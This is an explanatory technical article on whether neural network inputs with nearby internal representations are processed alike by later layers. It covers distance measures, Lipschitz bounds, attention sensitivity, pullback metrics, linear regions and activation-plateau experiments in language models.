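# Whether inputs with nearby internal representations are processed the same way by later layers

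## What counts as nearby and what counts as the same processing

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and puts out a new one. The vector that a layer produces for an input is called the input's representation, activation or internal state at that layer. Inputs with related content, such as two phrasings of one question, often have vectors that are close together. Many methods for explaining neural networks rely on the further assumption that if two inputs have nearby vectors at one layer, later layers process them the same way. Whether this is true depends on the definitions of "nearby" and "the same way".

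### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. It then carries one running vector per token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this vector the residual stream, and takes this way of describing transformers from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

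Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, for each position, an attention block assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, collects information from their vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to that position's vector. Then a feedforward block processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

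### Cutting the network in two

Pick any layer and write the whole network as

y = g(f(x)), with h = f(x).

Here x is the input, y is the output, h is the state at the chosen layer, and g is the downstream map, the function that all the later layers compute together. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, split image classifiers in the same way and call the two parts the representation map and the task map. In a transformer, h has to include the vectors at all token positions, because attention in the later layers uses all of them.

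Two inputs with exactly the same whole state h must produce the same output. The downstream map g depends only on h, so if f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), and every step in between is identical too.

In practice, computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change a sum slightly, and a server may change that order with the number of requests it is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which engineers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The model was set to pick its most probable token at every step, yet it produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made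 the order of additions independent of the server's load, all 1,000 completions matched. The mathematical argument still holds, but a difference the size of a rounding error is sometimes enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

Different prompts almost never produce exactly equal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard text-generating transformer starts from random weights and is trained for any finite number of ordinary steps, different prompts have different final states at the last token with probability one. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token state at any layer of the models they tested. In practice, then, the question is about states that are only close, or that a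 researcher has compared only in part. Anyone who assumes that such states are processed the same way has to decide which part of the state to compare, which distance to use, and what to count as the same processing.

### One position or all of them

Researchers often compare the vector at a single position, usually the last, but this can be very misleading. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) includes the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Before the first layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the word "in" and, in some models, on its place in the sequence. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, the two vectors are identical. Yet a competent model continues the first prompt with Rome and the second with Paris, because the information about the landmark is at an earlier position and attention has not yet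 moved it.

Deeper in the network, some of that information has reached the last position, and the two vectors there are further apart. But later layers can still draw more information from the earlier positions, so a small distance between the vectors at the last position doesn't limit how much the outputs differ. The vector at the last position determines the next-token prediction on its own only after the final attention block. When the model generates further tokens, it attends to the earlier positions again.

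Averaging over positions discards information in a different way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each sentence of a model's reasoning by the mean of its token vectors at layer 15, which gives 2,880 numbers per sentence. For clustering, it then keeps 100 combinations of those numbers, which retain about 78% of the variance, and scales each resulting vector to the same length. These steps are reasonable for sorting 25,000 sentences into groups, but the later layers work on the full set of token vectors, so two sentences can have the same compressed summary but differ in something those layers depend on.

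### Which distance

The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the straight-line distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles. A third measure divides the Euclidean distance by the length, or norm, of one of the vectors, which gives the distance as a fraction of that vector's length.

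A two-number state can show that closeness under these measures doesn't always match closeness in output. Let A = (10, 0.1), B = (10, −0.1), C = (5, 0.1) and 2A = (20, 0.2), and suppose the next layer ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 100.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Share of A's length | Cosine | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 2% | 0.9998 | +10 and −10 |
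| A and C | 5 | 50% | 0.99995 | +10 and +10 |
| A and 2A | 10 | 100% | 1 | +10 and +20 |

A is close to B and far from C in Euclidean distance, but its output is the opposite of B's and the same as C's. Cosine similarity ranks C slightly closer to A than B is, but all three pairs would pass a threshold of 0.99. A and 2A have a cosine similarity of 1, yet their outputs differ by a factor of two. This downstream map responds only to the second coordinate, and none of the three measures takes that into account. To guarantee anything about the outputs from a distance, we need to know something about g, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move for each unit the state moves.

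One reason to prefer cosine similarity for transformers is that a normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to a standard length. Ferrando and colleagues explain that LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other newer models use, only rescales. With either version, doubling a vector leaves the next block's input almost unchanged. Doubling still affects the overall computation, because the block adds its output to a vector that is now twice as large, so the addition has proportionally less effect. Some researchers use both measures. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, train with a penalty that combines squared Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

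An absolute distance also means very little unless the model and layer are specified. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the closest pair of last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. In Phi-4-mini, the corresponding distances were 0.014, 1.336 and 9.020. In Llama, a distance of 0.5 is 500 times the smallest distance at the first layer, but at the last layer it is smaller than the distance between any two states tested.

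### Same behaviour

Two states lead to the same behaviour when the later layers map them to the same output, or nearly the same. For a classifier, the simplest check is whether the predicted labels match. This check is coarse because it treats 51% and 99% confidence in "cat" as the same result.

Language models put out a probability for every token, and a common way to compare two such sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

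KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. With two possible tokens, P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it comes to about 0.37 with natural logarithms; with P and Q exchanged it is about 0.51, so the order matters. If the outputs in the example above are the log-odds of answering "yes", A gives "yes" a probability of 99.995% and B gives it 0.005%. The divergence between A and B is then almost exactly 10, and between A and C it is zero.

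KL divergence suits questions about the full output because it detects any change, in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it also detects changes a researcher may not care about. For a narrow task, such as choosing between Rome and Paris, they most trust the difference between the two answers' logits.

### Same mechanism

A stricter standard also requires the later layers to reach the output through the same internal steps. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network in which two states produce the same output through different steps. It has three hidden units whose activations add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. One natural class-A state activates only the second unit, at 0.5, for a score of 0.5. They then take a class-B state and add the average difference between the two classes. The resulting artificial state also scores 0.5, but its score comes entirely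 from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural state in the example. Comparing only the scores would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues use the term "behavioral null-space" for changes to a state that leave the output the same, like the move from A to C in the table, and they point out that such changes may still alter the steps in between.

Researchers usually study a model's internal processing with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on a second prompt while overwriting some of the activations with the saved ones, and observe how the output changes. For example, copying activations from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run may raise the logit for "Paris". Patches are informative when they replace one position, one block or one attention head, because replacing the whole state at a layer just reproduces the first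 prompt's output.

A model's output can stay the same even when the mechanism producing it changes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer, so corrupting one of them has no visible effect. They also discuss backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job, and then at least partly compensate for its loss.

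It is also hard to determine how much two inputs share a mechanism in a full model. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built variants of four simple tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did, so a shared task is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. They also extracted a single circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, where 1 matches the full model. The circuits for each task alone largely failed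 on the other, so a single circuit that performs well can apparently contain two mechanisms.

Conversely, circuits can look different even when they process inputs the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their method detected a difference in small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules. They did not examine individual token positions or features inside a component, so finer differences may remain. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results by proving that,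 under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A claim of "same mechanism" therefore needs to specify the level of detail at which the steps match.

### Where researchers rely on the assumption

Explanations by example rely most openly on the assumption that inputs with nearby representations are processed the same way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes the basic method, which is to find the examples whose hidden-layer activations are nearest to those of an input and present them as the cases the model treats as most similar. *NObSP* (2026) compares inputs by the cosine between vectors of contributions to the predicted class, and draws the stronger conclusion, about mechanism, that the network forms its prediction for an input much as it does for the retrieved neighbours.

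*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes a behavioural check for nearest-neighbour explanations, which tests whether inputs that share the same nearest prototype also receive the same prediction. The result can depend on the layer. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compared layers of image classifiers and found that the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction best at the last layer. This is roughly what one would expect, since little of the network remains after that layer to give neighbours different predictions.

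Clustering relies on a similar assumption about groups. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls it natural to suppose that activations group words by syntax and meaning, so that clusters represent latent concepts. The evidence does not always support this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* compared its 12 clusters with separate labels for each sentence's role in the reasoning, found agreement of 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then referred to the clusters by number instead of by name. Even better agreement would not have shown whether later layers process the members of a cluster the same way. Rai and colleagues address that question more directly by clustering examples on estimates of how much each connection in the model matters for each one, but they still treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

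Probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, raise a related problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows "that information is decodable, not that the model uses it". Some tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how a model reached its output, also rely on the assumption that nearby representations are processed the same way, because they take a small distance between two representations as evidence that the explanation is right.

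## What closeness guarantees mathematically

Later layers process two identical whole states identically. If the states are only close, the usual guarantee is that the outputs differ by at most some multiple of the distance between the states. That multiple is often so large that the guarantee has no practical use.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

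‖g(h) − g(h′)‖ ≤ L ‖h − h′‖

for every pair of states h and h′. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, set out the standard rules for bounding it. Multiplication by a matrix has a constant equal to the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Common nonlinear units have a constant of 1, including the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When layers run one after another, the product of their constants is a bound for the whole chain.

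These products grow quickly. If each of 20 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the bound for all 20 is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Suppose a language model's top next-token logit leads the second by 2. The top token cannot change if every logit moves by less than 1, but a bound of 3,300 guarantees this only for states less than 0.0003 apart. The closest last-token states that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.129 apart, more than 400 times that distance.

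The actual stretching is usually much smaller than the bound. To grow by the full factor of 3,300, a difference would have to leave each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so researchers generally use upper bounds. Even an exact constant would describe only the worst pair of states. In the earlier example with A, B and C, L is exactly 100. The bound equals the true output difference of 20 for A and B, which are 0.2 apart, but it allows a difference of 500 for A and C, whose outputs are the same.

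Residual connections make the bound grow faster, because each block adds its output to its input. A block with a constant of 1 gives a layer with a bound of 2, and 20 such layers have a bound of about a million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, redesigned the residual connections and limited the weights during training to control the bound. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest activation in that model over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the model was operating very far from the worst case.

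Small bounds are achievable on easier tasks and can be useful there. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers with about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. For transformers, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes constraining the Lipschitz constant as an open problem.

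### Attention and the length of the text

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof considers a token whose vector is zero. Attention weights depend on products between token vectors, so this token attends equally to every position. Moving its vector slightly away from zero shifts the weights, and the effect on the output grows without limit as the other tokens become more different.

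In the simplest version, each token is a single number and the learned weights equal 1. The output at the zero token then changes at a rate of 1/N plus the variance of the N token values. For three tokens with values 0, s and −s, this rate grows without limit as s increases, so no single L bounds it for every s. The rate is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100.

Transformers avoid this extreme because normalisation limits the size of the vectors that reach attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens, each with length at most R, the constant of one attention head is at most

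√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

The matrix A scores pairs of tokens, and the matrix V transforms the vectors that attention collects. For a fixed R, the bound grows like √n. Sensitivity does grow at that rate for some constructed inputs, so the worst-case rate can't be slower for texts of realistic length.

They then measured sensitivity on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In the language model BERT, sensitivity grew roughly like the fourth root of the number of tokens, n. At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the sensitivity, whereas the √n rate would quadruple it. In the trained GPT-2, sensitivity sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors after normalisation.

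More recent bounds depend on the actual attention weights. The bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) includes a term for how strongly the softmax responds to small changes in its scores. If a token divides its attention between two positions in shares p and 1 − p, this term is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 split. On 5,000 images, the bound for a large vision transformer was considerably tighter than earlier ones.

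Using a different distance can also remove the dependence on length. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) measures distance by the token that moves farthest and obtains a bound for attention that does not depend on the number of tokens. This guarantee differs from a Euclidean one. If each of 100 tokens moves by 0.1, Emadi's distance is 0.1 (before any rescaling for vector width), but the Euclidean distance over the whole state is 1.

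The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a token spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions. In the Euclidean measure that Yudin and colleagues use, the softmax has a sensitivity of only 0.01. Emadi compares the largest change in any score with the total change in attention weights, and by this measure the softmax is as sensitive as possible when attention is evenly spread. Both results are correct. Slightly raising half the scores and lowering the other half is a small change when measured by the largest change in any score, but a much bigger one when measured by adding up the squares of all the changes.

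Normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded, but its own worst-case constant is large. Emadi bounds this constant by the layer's largest scaling weight divided by √ε, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With a scaling weight of 1 and the common setting ε = 0.00001, this is about 316. In Emadi's bound for a full layer, the normalisation constant multiplies both the attention block's constant and the feedforward block's constant. Even if each block had a constant of 1, the bound would be about 100,000 for one layer and about 10¹⁰⁰ for 20 layers.

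This worst case occurs only for unusual vectors. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that LayerNorm becomes less sensitive as the spread of a vector's entries grows, because its output depends little on the vector's scale. A change of a given size has about a tenth of the effect on [10, 20, 30] that it has on [1, 2, 3]. Sensitivity is highest when the entries are almost equal, as in [100, 100, 100]. A bound that only has to hold near one state can therefore be far smaller than a bound for all possible states.

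### A distance based on the network's own sensitivity

The Jacobian J describes how the downstream map g responds near a particular state h. It is a matrix of derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each coordinate of the state. For a small step d,

g(h + d) ≈ g(h) + Jd,

so the squared change in the output is approximately dᵀJᵀJd. We can use this quantity as the squared length of the step, which makes two nearby states far apart if the outputs differ a lot and close if they barely differ. Mathematicians call this a pullback metric, because it carries the distance between outputs back to an earlier space.

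In the example with A, B and C, J is the row (0, 100). The new distance from A is 20 to B, 10 to 2A and 0 to C. Because this downstream map is linear, these distances exactly equal the differences in output. B is now the furthest from A, although it is the closest in Euclidean distance.

For other maps the formula is reliable only for small steps. Take a state with one coordinate and let g(h) = 100 × max(0, h − 0.1). At h = 0 the Jacobian is zero, so the formula gives no change, but a step of 0.2 changes the output by 10. For larger distances, one can divide a path between two states into small steps and add up the lengths the formula gives, and the total is never less than the difference between the outputs. If the distance is zero, the outputs are the same, but the intermediate layers may still process the two states differently. To detect that, a researcher would have to calculate the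 distance using the Jacobians of those layers too.

For language models it is natural to measure the change in output by KL divergence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show that for a small step d at an intermediate layer,

KL ≈ ½ dᵀGd, with G = JᵀHJ.

Here J is the Jacobian from that layer to the final vector, which the model converts into logits. H is the covariance of the vectors the model uses to score each token, weighted by the current token probabilities. A direction has a large effect under G if moving along it changes the relative scores of tokens that already have substantial probability.

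With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to ½p(1 − p)δ², where p is the probability of one token and δ is the change in its log-odds. A change of 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005 when p = 0.5, but only about one millionth when p = 0.99995. The formula can be very inaccurate for large changes. If the outputs in the A and B example are log-odds, it gives a divergence of about 0.009 between A and B, while the true value is almost 10.

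Wang and colleagues used G for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. They tried to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Replacing G with Euclidean distance in the same method made the median unwanted divergence 1.3 times as high in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The tests covered only three kinds of verb inflection, but they suggest that Euclidean distance does not capture something important about these models' internal states.

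Calculating G exactly is impractical for a model with eight billion parameters, so Wang and colleagues approximated its effect with a few hundred partial runs of the model per case. The amount of computation required may be one reason Euclidean distance remains common. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that activations can be close in Euclidean distance and far apart under this kind of metric, or the reverse, but does not compute the metric in its experiments. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) applies the same idea to the embedded prompt. Of the three pullback metrics it considers, only the one based on H, known as the Fisher information, is calibrated to the divergence between output distributions.

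Training also affects how a network stretches distances. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated how much the part of a network from the input to a hidden layer enlarges a small volume around each input. They did this along paths that gradually blended one image into another, such as a handwritten 7 into a 6 or a horse into a frog. The digit classifier showed no clear pattern along the path before training, but after training the enlargement was greatest near the point where the predicted class changed. In a 34-layer image classifier, the contrast in enlargement between the boundary and the original images increased with depth.

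This gives some support to the idea that closeness in a deep layer is more informative than closeness in pixels, since the network tends to spread out inputs near a class boundary. The evidence is limited to toy tasks and to lines and planes through image space, and networks trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, showed no clear pattern. Volume also doesn't measure how much a map stretches each direction. A map that stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and shrinks another by the same factor leaves areas unchanged. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found boundaries close to natural images within large subspaces, across several architectures and datasets, so a short step from an image can change the predicted class.

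### Linear regions

Networks built from ReLU units allow a more exact statement. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and then passes the input along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, only multiplications by fixed weights and additions of fixed numbers remain. All states with the same on/off pattern therefore go through one affine map,

g(h) = Wh + b,

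with the same matrix W and vector b. A set of states with one pattern is a linear region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that each such region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Sharing a region is the strictest usable definition of "same mechanism" for these networks, because the same units are on and the same weights apply to both states. It is different from being close and from producing the same output. For example, g(h) = max(0, h) + max(0, −h) computes |h| with two ReLU units. The states 0.01 and −0.01 are very close and have the same output, but each turns on a different unit, so they are in different regions. The states 0.01 and 50 share a region even though they are far apart and have different outputs. A and B in the earlier example also share a region,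 because that downstream map is linear everywhere, but their outputs are opposite.

Within a region, two outputs differ by exactly W(h − h′), so the Jacobian distance holds for steps of any size within the region. The output is continuous at a boundary, but its rate of change can jump there.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed these regions as basic units for explaining networks. They give each region a code with one digit per unit in the chosen layers, 1 for on and 0 for off. The code identifies both a region of the state space and a path through the later layers. Scaling a state keeps its direction but can move it across boundaries and turn later units on or off, which helps explain why two states that point in the same direction can lead to different results. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture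 of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah, although the cosine similarity between the original and scaled activations is 1.

The main practical difficulty is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. The state at one late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 alone has 40,768 coordinates. Requiring two inputs to match on every later unit is probably too strict for most comparisons. Black and colleagues expect nearby regions to have similar affine maps, and report that region boundaries are denser where the meaning of the input changes. Their expectation is reasonable because crossing one boundary usually switches only one unit. But the effect of that switch depends on the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so the number of matching digits in two codes does not limit how much their maps differ.

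Many language models use smooth units such as GELU or Swish, which change gradually instead of switching on and off. These models have no exact linear regions, and the slope can differ at every state. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for such networks. Attention also multiplies token vectors by weights that depend on those same vectors, so even a transformer with ReLU feedforward blocks does not apply one affine map throughout a region. Researchers can still compare the Jacobians or later activations of two states, but they have to choose a similarity threshold.

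### Closeness at one token position

All these guarantees apply to the whole state. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts showed why a small distance at one position is not enough.

A two-token example shows how far apart the outputs can be. Each token's state is a single number, x₁ for the first token and x₂ for the last. At the last position, the next attention block scores each position j by x₂xⱼ, turns the two scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of x₁ and x₂.

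| First token x₁ | Last token x₂ | Weight on first token | Output at last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| −10 | 0 | 0.50 | −5.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 7.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows, the last token's state is identical, so the distance at that position is exactly zero under any measure, but the outputs are 5 and −5. If the rest of the network produces "yes" for positive numbers and "no" for negative ones, the answers are opposite. Replacing 10 and −10 with larger numbers can make the gap between the outputs arbitrarily large, so no value of L lets the last-position distance bound that gap. Normalisation would limit the gap, but the answers could still be opposite.

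For small steps d₁ and d₂ at the two positions, the output changes by approximately J₁d₁ + J₂d₂, where J₁ and J₂ are the parts of the Jacobian for each position. Comparing only the last position gives d₂ and misses the J₁d₁ term. In the first two rows, d₂ is zero, J₁ is 0.5 and d₁ is −20, so J₁d₁ accounts for the full change of −10.

Two inputs whose states have the same average across positions can still produce different outputs. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) both average 5, but the output at the last position is 5 for the first and almost exactly 10 for the second.

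The other tokens also affect how much a difference at the last position matters. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by 2.32 when x₁ is 10 but by 0.07 when x₁ is 1. The proof by Kim and colleagues uses this effect, with sensitivity at one token growing with the spread of the others. A threshold for "close enough" that works in one context may therefore be far too loose in another.

The distance at a single position is enough to apply the bounds above in one common case, when a researcher runs the same prompt twice and changes one layer's vector at only that position in the second run. The layer's other vectors stay the same, so the distance at the changed position equals the distance between the whole states. Two different prompts rarely meet this condition, because their vectors usually differ at several positions.

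## How a language model responds when its internal state is moved

The bounds above describe the worst case that a network's weights allow. To find out what a trained language model does in practice, researchers take an activation from a real run, move it by a chosen amount and measure how much the output changes. In most models they have tested, the output hardly changes when the activation moves a short distance, then changes quickly as it moves farther. How far the activation can move before that happens depends strongly on the direction.

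### Moving one activation

The experiment is a form of activation patching. The researcher runs a prompt and saves the activation at one token position, usually the last, in an early layer, then runs the same prompt with a moved copy of that activation in its place. The researcher compares the two runs using either the KL divergence between their next-token predictions or the distance between their vectors in a late layer, and repeats the procedure with larger moves.

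One way to move the activation is to interpolate, which means going in a straight line toward another vector b. The moved copy is a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1. The other way is to rotate a toward a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u.

Here α is the angle of rotation, and u is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. Rotation separates the effect of direction from the effect of length. It moves the vector by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, which is 17% at 10 degrees, 68% at 40 degrees and 141% at 90 degrees.

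### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using ten-token pieces of web text. They rotated the last-position activation just before the second layer in random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose. A rotation of that size moves the vector by about two thirds of its length and reduces its cosine similarity to the original to 0.77. The worst-case bounds could not have guaranteed stability over that distance.

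When the experiment started instead from artificial points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change as soon as the state moved. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau. The comparison suggests that a trained model has plateaus around the states that text produces, but not everywhere.

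### Stable regions between two prompts

Random directions mostly lead to states that no text produces. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved from one real activation to another. They took the last-position activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, and ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + t(B − A). For 50 values of t, they measured

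d(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖,

where F maps the patched activation to the last layer's vector at the same position. The models came from the Qwen2 and OLMo families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The curve was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat zones stable regions. For two prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, and they conclude that both activations probably lie in one region. This conclusion is less secure because they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows that the output changes at a steady rate, but not that the total change is small.

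Janiak and colleagues also took 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books and plotted the median curve for each model. Larger models had sharper jumps. In models with random weights the curves were almost straight, and they sharpened during training, so the regions result from training, not from the architecture alone. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later experiments with rotations showed plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

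They suggest that the regions follow distinctions in meaning, but their own larger comparison, in Qwen2-0.5B, points to a simpler explanation, which is whether the prompts end in the same token. The pairs with the flattest slopes consistently did, even when the passages had nothing else in common, such as "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The pairs with the steepest jumps ended in different tokens. This pattern is expected after a single layer, where the vector at the last position still depends heavily on the last token. Patching also leaves the first prompt's earlier positions in place, so most of the second prompt's context never enters the run. In Qwen2-1.5B, they still saw a smoother jump when patching after the seventh layer, but they did not repeat the comparison of meanings there.

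### Same output, different steps

Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with the much smaller linear regions of ReLU networks. Qwen2 has no ReLU units, but its feedforward blocks contain gates, numbers that control how much each hidden unit contributes. A gate changing sign is the nearest equivalent of a ReLU switching on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, the researchers counted how many of the last layer's 4,864 gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. A path typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign.

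This count compares the two ends of the path, which usually lie in different stable regions and have different outputs. The units that differ between the ends probably don't all switch together at the boundary. In a step-by-step count in GPT-2 Large, the number of units that switched per unit of distance rose only moderately at the boundary, so many units presumably switch inside the plateaus too. If so, the later layers can use different sets of units for two states in the same plateau and still produce nearly the same output. Similar outputs would then not imply the same mechanism, at least if that means the same units are switched on.

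Later layers can still carry information about a change to the internal state when the model's answer stays the same. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models received two sentences, for example one about dogs and one about Montréal. The experimenters disturbed the activations of one sentence, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which sets random entries to zero. Over a range of strengths, the models answered easy questions about the sentences perfectly and could also identify which sentence had been disturbed. The disturbance must have reached the later layers in some form, since it affected the answer to one question and not the other. So whether a state counts as being on a plateau can depend on which output the researcher measures.

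### How the layers produce a plateau

Experimenters studied how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They interpolated between the activations of prompts that differed only in the last token, patched the results into the model, and recorded the activations in every later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer flattening them a little more and sharpening the jump between them. Patching at an earlier layer made the final plateaus flatter. When the number of layers between patching and measurement was held fixed, early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones, but all layers seemed to have the same kind of effect.

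To separate the effects of the attention and feedforward blocks (MLPs), the experimenters fixed the output of every attention block at its average over the whole path. This had little effect on the plateaus, but fixing the outputs of the feedforward blocks instead made them disappear. Normalisation does not seem to be essential, because a version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical curves. The plateaus end where the feedforward blocks are most sensitive, because the norm of their Jacobians spikes at the same point on the path as the jump in the output.

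A one-dimensional example shows how weak effects in single layers can add up. Let t be a state's position between two real activations at 0 and 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. The slope of this function is 0 at both ends and 1.5 at t = 0.5.

| Layers passed | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.784 |
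| 2 | 0.120 | 0.389 | 0.611 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 0.737 | 0.995 |

After four layers, the states that began at 0.30 and 0.70 are almost at the two ends, and the gap between the states that began at 0.45 and 0.55 has grown nearly fivefold. After 20 layers, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which is the worst-case figure from the earlier Lipschitz example. That bound is correct, but it describes only a narrow zone where few real activations fall.

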